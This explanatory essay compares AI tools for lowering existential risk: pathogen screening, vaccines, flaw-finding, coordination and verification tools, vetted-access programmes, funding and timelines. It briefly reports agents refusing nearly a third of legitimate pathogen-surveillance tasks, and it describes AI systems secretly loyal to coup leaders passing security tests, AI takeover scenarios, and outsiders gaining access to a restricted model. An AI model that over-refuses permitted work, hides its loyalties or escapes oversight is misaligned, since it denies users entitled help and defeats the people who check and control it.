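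AI makes screening harder as well as easier. AI-redesigned sequences have exposed weaknesses in screening software, and its developers have updated it in response. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based on fixed lists could quickly become obsolete. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in the biology magazine *The Scientist*, calls for systems that predict what a sequence would do, instead of only checking whether it resembles a known threat. AI models are well suited to such predictions, but developers would have to keep false alarms rare. If a supplier handled 100,000 harmless orders a month and its software wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to investigate 1,000 harmless orders every month.

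### Vaccines, treatments and protection

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. A month later it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted organisations access to the model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a wider plan to help experts find promising treatments, develop diagnostic tests, interpret early warnings and plan for emergencies. The company also promises to measure whether its models make society better prepared.

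These are aims and commitments, and the plan does not name any vaccine, treatment or diagnostic test developed through the programme. OpenAI acknowledges that progress also depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public trust, and it wants measurements that separate promising demonstrations from "validated progress". By that standard, Rosalind Biodefense has not yet been shown to reduce pandemic risk.

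AI could save much more time in designing a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus than it could have saved with Covid. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Even if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved only a few days out of eleven months, because most of the time went on testing and manufacturing. Moderna's team could work quickly because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which part of the virus to target. Without that knowledge, finding a good target might take months or years, and AI could greatly shorten that by narrowing the search.

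AI could help plan clinical trials of vaccines, recruit volunteers and analyse results, but it cannot make people's immune systems respond faster. Regulators also need time to see whether a vaccine is safe and works. Funders who want vaccines sooner may therefore gain more by preparing factories and trial sites in advance than by improving the model that designs the vaccine.

A new vaccine can't be the first response to a fast outbreak because it would take too long to develop. If 1,000 infections kept doubling every three days, they would in theory reach the world's population in about 69 days, though real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and fewer remain to infect. OpenAI's plan and Zaremba's essay both include better respiratory protection and cleaner indoor air. Good masks and air filters can work against an airborne virus before anyone has identified it, and governments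 can stockpile the masks and install the filters years in advance.

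## How protective tools can be turned to harm

Many AI tools that could lower existential risk are *dual use*, meaning that they can be used for harm as well as protection. A tool may provide a skill that both attackers and defenders need, shift power towards a small group, or help people commit too early to a threat or a decision.

### Attacks, power grabs and early commitments

An AI agent that can find software flaws for maintainers to repair can also find them for criminals to exploit. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes several operations that Anthropic disrupted, including Russian-aligned spying on more than 20 organisations and the production of exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws) by a group of Chinese undergraduates.

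A tool can also do harm without breaking into anything. A confidential mediator that helps two states reach a treaty could also help two companies fix prices, or help army officers plan a coup without revealing themselves until enough others had joined. Good forecasts could help the plotters choose when to act. Forethought worries that the richest actors could buy the best forecasts. This problem would be most serious if forecasts kept improving as users spent more on computing.

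Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more extreme shift of power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them, and developers could hide that loyalty well enough for military robots to pass security tests. A few senior people might also have sole access to the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking. Protective work could contribute to this last danger, because when a government restricts access to its strongest hacking model for good reasons, only a small group of insiders can use it.

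The third danger comes from AI delegates that can make binding promises, for example by running on code that the other side can inspect and nobody can change. Such promises can help people cooperate, since a delegate could promise to honour a deal if and only if the other delegate makes the same promise. But they can also lead to a *commitment race*, in which each side hurries to lock in its demands first.

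Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each delegate can either stay flexible or commit to demanding 70. If neither commits, each state gets 50. If only one commits, the other state gets 30. If both commit, the talks collapse and both states get nothing. When the delegates choose at the same moment and each commits 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy. Both then commit in 16% of negotiations, and each state gets 42 on average, less than the 50 it would get if neither delegate could commit. In a military crisis, a collapse could mean war. Very fast delegates would make this more dangerous, because officials would have less time to step in.

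*Lock-in* happens when a decision outlasts the reasons for it and nobody can reverse it. For example, AI companies might sign an automatically enforced agreement that divides the world's computing power for thirty years, based on forecasts that prove wrong within two. In the worst case, a ruler could use the same enforcement tools to make a regime permanent, which would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

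### What makes a tool favour defence

The *offence–defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it for a particular goal, type of conflict and set of actors, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI as a whole favours attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether scoring the balance is very useful even within computer security, since the aim is to shift the balance towards defence whatever the score.

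A tool can only favour defence if defenders use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that arguments for a defensive advantage assume organisations will invest in security. A better tool for finding software flaws may greatly help people attacking a hospital, but it does nothing for the hospital if it runs old software and has no security staff.

Defenders also have to act on the tool's output quickly enough. Open-source maintainers are struggling to keep up and have a backlog of unpatched flaws. In biology, defenders may never catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

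Another factor is whether other people can see how someone is using the tool. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states feel safer when they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A missile shield might alarm other states more than a stockpile of masks would, because the shield could protect a state from retaliation after it had struck first. It is often hard to tell how someone is using an AI tool, since a person who scans open-source code on a private computer looks the same from outside whether they plan to report the flaws or exploit them.

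The balance can also change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a system with *N* unknown flaws, in which the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

When an attacker and a defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly all of them, and the attacker has fewer left to use. Similarly, an attacker can go around a wall that covers only half a border.

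The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. If the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws becomes *A* × (*N* − *rD*) / *N*. The table is for a system with ten flaws. Its last column sets *r* to 12%, the share of Anthropic's reports that open-source maintainers had patched by November 2026.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all its finds | If it repairs half | If it repairs 12% |
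|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, making both sides better at finding flaws always helps the attacker. The same flaw-finding tool can therefore favour attackers in one project and defenders in another, depending on whether anyone has time to write patches.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders benefit when they and attackers tend to discover the same flaws. They probably will if they use similar AI models, so heavy reliance on a few models could help defenders in this respect.

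The defender's final victory in this model depends on the supply of flaws running out. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that it does under certain conditions. Suppose an AI system is open to *N* possible attacks, each unresolved attack has at least a chance *ε* of discovery in every round of testing, every repair works, and no later update undoes one. The defender will then have blocked them all, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, after

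ln(*N*/*δ*) / *ε*

rounds. For 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of discovery per round and 95% confidence, that is 991 rounds. Ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds, whereas doubling the chance of discovery would halve the total.

The result changes if new kinds of attack keep appearing, for example because developers let a model read longer documents or use more tools. The defender will still block each attack eventually, but there may always be another that works. The result also depends on conditions that are hard to meet, since further training can weaken a model's earlier safeguards.

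Attackers can use AI against the defences themselves. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. Part of the attacker's benefit comes from making the defender's AI less effective, and this part grows from zero as the defender relies more on AI. A defensive tool that does well in early trials may therefore do worse once it is common enough for attackers to study.

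If offence is very strong, a modest improvement in defence could leave states worse off for a while. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, but worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then spend heavily on weapons and still sometimes fight large wars. When offence is very strong, wars are more likely but shorter and smaller. The argument doesn't carry over to engineered pandemics, where a strong offensive advantage gives no reason to expect a small disaster.

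### Forethought's case for coordination tools

Forethought wants to speed up only the defence-favoured versions of tools for negotiation, arbitration and inspection, and judges that the benefits of some of these outweigh the harms. Besides helping developers avoid a race, better coordination could help the public organise against anyone who misuses the same tools. Forethought also expects people to build coordination tools anyway, with less thought for the dangers if nobody careful gets involved. It thinks some uses, such as openly run group discussions, carry little risk.

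If others will build these tools anyway, that is a stronger reason to influence how they are built than to speed them up. If a confidential mediator will be built regardless, for example, a careful team can do the most good by influencing which version becomes standard. If the team also speeds up the technology, copies without its safeguards may arrive sooner too.

Forethought observes that small groups with clear shared interests already find it fairly easy to organise, which is how cartels and oligarchies form. A group of five has only 10 pairs of people who might need to agree, while a group of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Tools that make coordination easier should therefore help large, scattered groups the most. But conspirators also have to find one another without being exposed, and trust that nobody will defect. Private matchmaking and confidential verification would help with both.

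A tool is more likely to favour the public if it mainly helps large groups coordinate, and more likely to favour plotters if it helps people cooperate in secret. A facilitator that summarises thousands of opinions and publishes the result is one of the safer tools. A treaty inspector needs confidential data, but the parties can publish the treaty and the questions the inspector answers. Forethought's *background networking*, in which AI helpers search for people with compatible wishes, is much harder to classify. States and companies can use the wishes for surveillance if they are visible, but keeping them private lets criminals find partners unnoticed. Forethought says it isn't sure how to solve this.

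It also acknowledges uncertainty about which designs are best, reports no convincing analysis from anyone else, and treats the overall balance of harm and benefit as an open question. This uncertainty is a good argument for more research and small, low-stakes trials, but a weak one for putting these tools into general use quickly.

A reader who favours much of this technology raised the familiar problem of shared blind spots. If most mediators run on Claude, they will all handle the same types of conflict badly. A slight preference for the richer party would skew thousands of agreements the same way, and a trick that fooled one mediator would probably fool the rest. The reader also worried about how much power this would give AI companies.

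### Restricting some tools and spreading others

People can try to limit these harms in four main ways, each with a cost.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Differential access | Defenders get a capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else | Some defenders miss out, and whoever grants access gains power |
| Broad distribution | No small group has the tool to itself | Malicious people get it too |
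| Transparency of use | Others can spot misuse | Users lose privacy |
| Limits built into the design | The tool does only the protective job | It is less flexible, and an unrestricted model may do the harmful job anyway |

AI companies use differential access for their strongest cyber and biological capabilities, restricting who can use them. Forethought, by contrast, thinks forecasting tools are most likely to be beneficial if many people have them. Both positions can be right, because these kinds of tools can cause harm in different ways.

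With a biological weapon, one malicious user can be enough. If each user has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a million (an invented figure), the risk is about 1% with 10,000 users and 63% with a million. Giving the tool to additional honest scientists does not cancel out this risk unless they can stop the attack or limit its damage.

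A forecasting tool does much of its harm by giving one person an advantage over another. If a company and its rivals can predict each other's plans, most of the advantage disappears. Restricting such a tool could therefore create the imbalance that makes it dangerous.

Some tools fall between these cases. Forethought describes *charter tech*, which would analyse a constitution or company charter and find ways to abuse it. Forethought favours distributing the tool widely, so that citizens can find the loopholes as easily as would-be autocrats can. But amending a constitution may take years, while an official might exploit a loophole within a day, so the tool seems likely to favour attackers at first. It would be safer to start with organisations that can change their rules quickly, or with rules that are still in draft.

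The same general-purpose model can forecast, negotiate and hack, so a company that withholds the whole model also withholds its useful abilities. The company can instead release the model and block particular tasks, but the software that detects harmful requests misses some of them and blocks some legitimate ones. In the trials on pathogen surveillance, some agents refused nearly a third of the legitimate tasks.

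Designers can sometimes avoid this by giving users the results of a capability without direct control of it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved security firms sell certain defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. For binding agreements, designers could add expiry dates, a delay before any threat takes effect, and a rule that officials must approve each threat. These limits would reduce the danger of a commitment race only if rivals accepted them too. Otherwise, a state whose threats take a week to become binding could lose to one whose threats bind immediately.

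### Who gets vetted access

By late 2026 Anthropic's programme had three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
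| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must verify their identity with a government document. Testing firms that want Red Team Access need a recognised accreditation or a similar public record. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic normally keeps data on how members use the models to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

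The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. The safeguards therefore work well on this test, but an independent researcher or volunteer maintainer, who can only apply for Defense Access, still can't use most of the model's offensive ability, which some defenders need to show that a flaw is dangerous.

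New firms, people without formal credentials, and those who can't afford a paid plan are therefore at a disadvantage. Large firms can get access more easily. Anthropic moved existing members of Project Glasswing into the top tier, while new applicants for that tier face an in-depth review conducted with the US government. Foreign power grid operators may not want an American agency to help decide who can test their systems.

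OpenAI runs a similar scheme, which it expanded in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). According to IT Brief New Zealand, verified users get fewer refusals on approved security work, and a smaller group can use a more permissive model under stricter checks and monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Restricting access to prevent misuse has therefore added to the danger of concentrated power. Independent appeals and published figures on who gets rejected would make that power easier to check.

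Access to biological models depends even more on belonging to an institution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with business contracts can apply for the specialised model, and academic laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan. A university laboratory in Kenya or Brazil could not use that plan, although an outbreak could start there. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a lower tier that gives vetted organisations access to the company's mainstream models.

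For its biodefence work, OpenAI counts government teams, national laboratories, trusted academic groups, responsible companies and non-profits as possible defenders. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. This is a sensible distinction, but OpenAI still has to decide whom to trust, and people who study the same dangers outside well-known institutions may struggle to prove they are trustworthy.

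### Leaks and benefits

The clearest known leak happened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group got into the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was located. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access but had not used it for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a contractor's systems.

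David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the first report, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 3,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, which is only a guess. But the incident does show that limiting access to about forty trusted organisations did not keep outsiders out for even a day. The group could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access once it found them.

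A restricted model also loses its advantage when other models catch up. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models. Attackers who can get what they need from a cheaper model have no reason to break into a vetted programme.

There is also some evidence of benefit. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws disclosed in the main public catalogue in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, after Anthropic and OpenAI had begun giving defenders their strongest models. The timing suggests that the programmes contributed, but researchers with ordinary models were searching for flaws too, and the figure includes flaws that were disclosed but not repaired. A better measure would compare vetted users with similar defenders who did not have access,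 by how many of these flaws each group found and repaired before anyone exploited them.

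## Which tools to build first

A funder choosing between tools should weigh five things: the size of the risk a tool affects, the share of that risk it could remove, how much sooner it would exist with funding than without, the chance that people will adopt it in time, and the harm it could do.

A rough formula combines all five. Let *r* be the monthly chance that a danger causes a catastrophe, *s* the share of that chance a tool removes once people use it, *a* the number of months by which the funder brings the tool forward, and *q* the chance of adoption in time. Let *h* be the extra chance of catastrophe from having the tool sooner, for example because attackers use it too. The net benefit is then

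*r* × *s* × *a* × *q* − *h*.

To compare projects of different sizes, the funder would divide this by the cost.

Because the first four numbers are multiplied, one very low number can make a tool's estimated value low even if the other three are high. An AI treaty inspector might remove a large share of a large risk, but it is worth nothing if no state signs a treaty. The formula also treats each tool separately, although some depend on others. Better forecasts might persuade leaders that they need a treaty, and AI mediators might help them write it. If inspection is the only missing step, funding it could be worth far more than improving forecasts that leaders already trust.

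### How the seven kinds of tool compare

In the table, an entry is "measured" if a trial or a count bears directly on it, "argued" if somebody has published reasons for it, and "guessed" if it is a rough judgement with neither.

| Tool | Risk affected | Share it could remove | Speed-up from extra effort | Adoption in time | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Nearly all (argued) | Small (guessed) | Up to about six months on ordinary questions (argued) | Low in governments (guessed) | Medium, since plotters could use it (argued) |
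| Checking claims | Nearly all, but indirectly (argued) | Very small (guessed) | Months (guessed) | Wrote half of the visible notes on X (measured) | Low to medium (guessed) |
| Mediation and negotiation | Races and wars (argued) | Medium, if rivals use it (guessed) | Months or more for use between states (guessed) | Low between states (guessed) | Collusion and commitment races (argued) |
| Verification | Races to build AI (argued) | Large, if states sign a treaty (guessed) | A year or more (guessed) | Low without political will (argued) | Low to medium (guessed) |
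| Alignment research | Loss of control over AI (argued) | Large, if it works on problems that are hard to check (guessed) | Weeks or months (guessed) | High, since AI companies can run it themselves (argued) | Faster progress in dangerous AI (argued) |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Stolen or escaped AI models (argued) | Small to medium (guessed) | Weeks for finding flaws, longer for repair (guessed) | Maintainers have patched 12% of Anthropic's reports (measured) | Attackers already use similar tools (measured) |
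| Detecting and blocking pathogens | Pandemics (argued) | Medium (guessed) | A year or more for parts that nobody else funds (guessed) | Partial, since many DNA buyers face no binding rules (argued) | Low for detection (guessed) |

The measured entries all concern adoption or harm. Nobody has measured what share of an existential risk any tool removes, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic's agents reduced ten faults in a small model, but the chance that a much more powerful system escapes human control might fall by a similar share or hardly at all. Two people who accept every trial result can therefore still rank the tools in opposite orders.

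### A tool the market wants and a neglected one

Suppose a funder can pay for either a scanner that finds flaws in companies' code, which businesses already want, or a confidential auditor for AI agreements, which hardly anyone will buy yet. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Scanner | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of catastrophe from the danger | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share the tool removes | 20% | 10% |
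| Months of speed-up | 1 | 12 |
| Chance of adoption in time | 80% | 20% |
| Extra chance of catastrophe from the tool | 20 in a million | 40 in a million |

The scanner removes 0.001 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.8, or 160 in a million, of risk and adds 20, for a net benefit of 140. The auditor removes 0.001 × 0.1 × 12 × 0.2, or 240 in a million, and adds 40, for a net benefit of 200. The auditor therefore has the larger net benefit, even though it is half as effective and a quarter as likely to find users.

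Small changes reverse the result.

| Change | Scanner | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 200 |
| The auditor arrives only 6 months sooner | 140 | 80 |
| The auditor's harm rises from 40 to 120 | 140 | 120 |
| The scanner arrives 2 months sooner instead of 1 | 300 | 200 |
| The auditor's harm rises to 300 | 140 | −60 |

With the other inputs fixed, the auditor beats the scanner only if its speed-up is more than nine months or its harm is below 100 in a million. Funders can't currently estimate either number that precisely.

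Neglect can also be a warning sign, because companies may ignore a tool that nobody would use as well as one whose benefits go to other people. If the auditor's chance of adoption were 10% instead of 20%, its net benefit would fall to 80, and it would lose the comparison. The best candidates are therefore tools whose users want them but can't pay, such as tools that help volunteer maintainers review patches. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes a similar gap in medicine, where some datasets would be very valuable to the public but no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

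### Rival priorities

Carlsmith puts automated alignment research first, because he thinks people alone would be too slow to keep up with AI that improves AI. He doesn't rule out strategies that rely only on restraint or on human researchers, but he would place "a large burden of proof" on them. His ranking depends on AI becoming useful for this research before it becomes able to take over, so someone who expects both to happen together has much less reason to agree.

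He also doubts that people focused on safety should try to improve society's general wisdom, institutions and reasoning, because the effect on the danger he cares about is too diffuse. He makes an exception for forecasting, partly because it provides clear numerical feedback for training AI systems and judging their work.

Forethought wants automated alignment research too, but it puts much more emphasis on reasoning and coordination tools. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity's approach to AI with landing on an unknown planet and stepping outside without checking for air, where the crew would survive only by luck. The series includes "guardian angels", which would warn people in real time when they are about to do something they may regret, and coaches that would help users think through difficult situations. Forethought had earlier proposed AI for philosophy,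 to help avoid subtle but catastrophic moral mistakes.

Carlsmith and Forethought disagree mainly about where the decisive failure is likely to occur. If a company deploys a dangerous system because its leaders misread the evidence or can't agree on a pause with a rival, tools that improve reasoning and negotiation could prevent it. If everyone understands the danger but nobody knows how to align the system, those tools can only give people more time to find out.

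The OpenAI Foundation gives biology and cybersecurity more prominence than Carlsmith or Forethought does. In the foundation's plan, Zaremba recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now regards as one part of a larger problem. The foundation chose four areas with large near-term risks where it could have an immediate effect: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people, which has little to do with extinction.

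This ranking makes most sense if people misusing AI are a more urgent danger than AI acting on its own. SecureBio reports that frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested in the expert's own area, which gives that view some support. Success on such tests doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through building a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill. But SecureBio seems right to conclude that the world needs defences that don't depend on any one company's safeguards.

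Zaremba's historical argument is weaker. He points out that people made fire and electricity safe by adding one protection after another, such as building codes, hydrants, insulated wires and independent testing. They learned what to add from a long series of fires and electrocutions, each of which killed only a small part of the population. That process is a good model for ordinary cyberattacks but a poor one for a pandemic or an AI takeover that leaves no one alive to learn from it.

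Others would restrain AI development before relying on any of these tools. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would want a long pause because they think people must become smarter to solve alignment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align the systems they will soon have, and they fear that China could steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself.

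In a later essay on restraint, Carlsmith agrees with much of this. Even if AI does all the alignment research, he says, how much time it has still matters. He wants developers and governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow down if the evidence gets worse. But he doesn't think safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for restraint. He worries that international limits could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which would have to slow down under such limits, though he writes only for himself.

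Part of the disagreement is about whether rivals would ever hold back. Carlsmith offers a simple model of two countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a game, suppose the first country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared outcome at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to win if both rush. The table shows the first country's average result, based on these invented values.

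| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| First country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The first country does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back gives the first country 63 instead of 50, and if the rival rushes, rushing gives it 33 instead of 16. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Agreement is easier here than in an ordinary arms race, because neither side wants to cheat if it is confident the other won't. But if the first country valued the shared outcome at only 50, holding back would give it at most 45, and it would rush whatever its rival did.

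The best tool depends on which of these games the countries are playing. In the stag hunt, verification should rank high because it could give each country confidence that the others will cooperate. If one side would rather win than share, it would also need to face a penalty for cheating. If one side doesn't believe in the danger, which Carlsmith accepts may be the case, inspectors can do little until forecasts or experiments change its mind.

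### How the time available changes the order

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

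Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason for changing their forecast was METR's report on Anthropic. They estimate from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. That is a big shift to base mainly on evidence from one company, especially when outsiders can't see most of that evidence. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would overturn the main conclusion.

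Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. If developers don't slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He considers a plan equally bad if it needs more time than the fastest forecasts allow or if it has no fallback when events take longer.

To see how that advice affects the order of tools, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fast tool is ready in month 6 and produces one unit of benefit a month. A slow tool needs a new institution, so it is ready only in month 24, but then it produces three units a month. Both stop mattering once people can no longer change the outcome of AI development.

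| Last month in which tools can help | Total benefit of the fast tool | Total benefit of the slow tool |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 33 | 27 | 27 |
| 60 | 54 | 108 |

If the last useful month is equally likely to be 12 or 60, the fast tool averages 30 and the slow one 54. The slow tool is the better choice even though it has a 50% chance of arriving too late to help. It stays ahead until the chance of the early date reaches 90%, but it would never come out ahead if it were only one and a half times as good as the fast tool. If all the danger comes at one moment, so that a tool only has to be ready by then, the 90% threshold falls to about 67%.

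So a forecast of 2027 does not by itself rule out slow tools. But slow tools have to be much better than fast ones to justify the wait, and their supporters have to argue that they are.

Several tools could help within a year. Funders could pay people to review and install software patches almost immediately. SecureBio plans to reach its three-day target for pathogen detection. Alignment agents already work on problems that a computer can grade. Funders of AI safety could start using AI forecasts in their own decisions without waiting for any government.

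Other tools depend on laws or agreements that may not be in place by the earliest forecast dates. American rules on DNA screening will not fully apply until October 2027, three months after the earliest of the extrapolated dates. States would probably need years to create a trusted mediator for arms talks. Inspection devices could be ready sooner, but only a treaty would give anyone the right to install them in a rival's data centre.

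People can still do some of the slow work early, such as testing inspection devices at a friendly data centre, drafting the questions an auditor would answer, and practising with a mediator on small disputes. Carlsmith suggests that coordination may need less capable AI than alignment research does, which is another reason to start on it. If so, even someone who considers alignment research more important might sensibly deploy coordination tools first.

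A pause would change the order again. In the example above, once both tools are ready, another twelve months of useful time adds 12 units of benefit from the fast tool and 36 from the slow one. People who expect governments to restrain AI therefore have more reason to build institutions, while those who think restraint is hopeless should favour tools that will work this year.

### Where the money and people go

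The largest public commitment to any of these tools in 2026 came from OpenAI the company, not the foundation that controls it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. The money covers subsidised access to its security models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships.

Biology comes next. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into the laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. OpenAI also led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a month after it backed another biosecurity startup, Valthos, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). This funding weakens the case for treating all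 of biodefence as neglected, although investors are unlikely to pay for a public monitoring network.

Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash to many recipients. A laboratory can't spend them on sequencing materials or couriers, for example. Credits also cost the company less than their stated value if it has computers to spare, so adding them to cash grants at that value exaggerates the total.

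The OpenAI Foundation gives cash, and in its resilience plan Zaremba said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It also expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion in resilience and the life sciences over a longer period. At the start of October, the foundation's home page still linked to the original plan as the latest news on resilience, so outsiders could not see how the money was divided between the four areas. One grant whose recipient is known is the $17.2 million for pathogen detection, which would be about 13% of the $130 million if it was part of that sum.

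Mahajan and Trefethen announced more than $125 million in September for health datasets, almost as much as the first resilience grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million to explore how AI could help their work. These may be good uses of money, but they have little to do with existential risk, and the foundation's headline figures combine spending on such programmes with spending on resilience.

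Money for reasoning tools comes in much smaller amounts. The Future of Life Foundation paid each of its 2025 fellows $25,000–50,000 for twelve weeks of work on reasoning and coordination tools. It also offered office space near San Francisco, advice, and a chance to present projects to funders. It argued that clear thinking and coordination will help whether AI advances gradually or suddenly. Clear thinking will help in both cases, but a tool that takes an institution two years to adopt will help only if AI advances gradually.

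Several projects from the fellowship have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, apparently from its staff. The foundation was also considering more fellowships but had not decided, according to the same reply. The best-known result is probably the bot that wrote the first approved AI note on X, if reports of its link to the fellowship are right. That is impressive for a few months' work, but it is little evidence of how the other projects have done.

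Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announces a second group of truth-seeking projects, funded jointly with the free-speech organisation FIRE. The first group had shared prototypes, including writing tools that preserve a user's own voice. These early products are still some way from being able to advise a government in a crisis.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports a wider range of work, and AI safety is one of several subjects its main track covers. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the fund's 2026 round totals $20–40 million, including $14–28 million for the main track. A separate round offers $2–4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment, the closest match among these programmes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's hope of making people more capable.

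The publicly announced funding best fits the OpenAI Foundation's ranking, with cybersecurity and biology well ahead, partly because OpenAI supplies so much of the money. It fits Forethought's ranking poorly. The $1 billion for cyber defence would pay for 20,000 of the largest reasoning fellowships, and none of these programmes has announced a comparable sum for negotiation or treaty verification, where funding might most easily speed up progress by a year. Carlsmith's ranking can't be checked this way, because AI companies run alignment agents on their own computers and don't fully disclose what they spend on them.

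Restraint is different because it requires leaders to agree to slow down, although money can pay for research, campaigns and inspection devices. One advocate of restraint, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, which gives him some influence over a very large budget. Mowshowitz reports that two months later Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If the rest of the board comes to agree, inspection tools would be an obvious place for the foundation to spend more.

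Nobody seems to have counted how many people are building the tools Forethought wants, so we can't compare its 30% target with the actual share.
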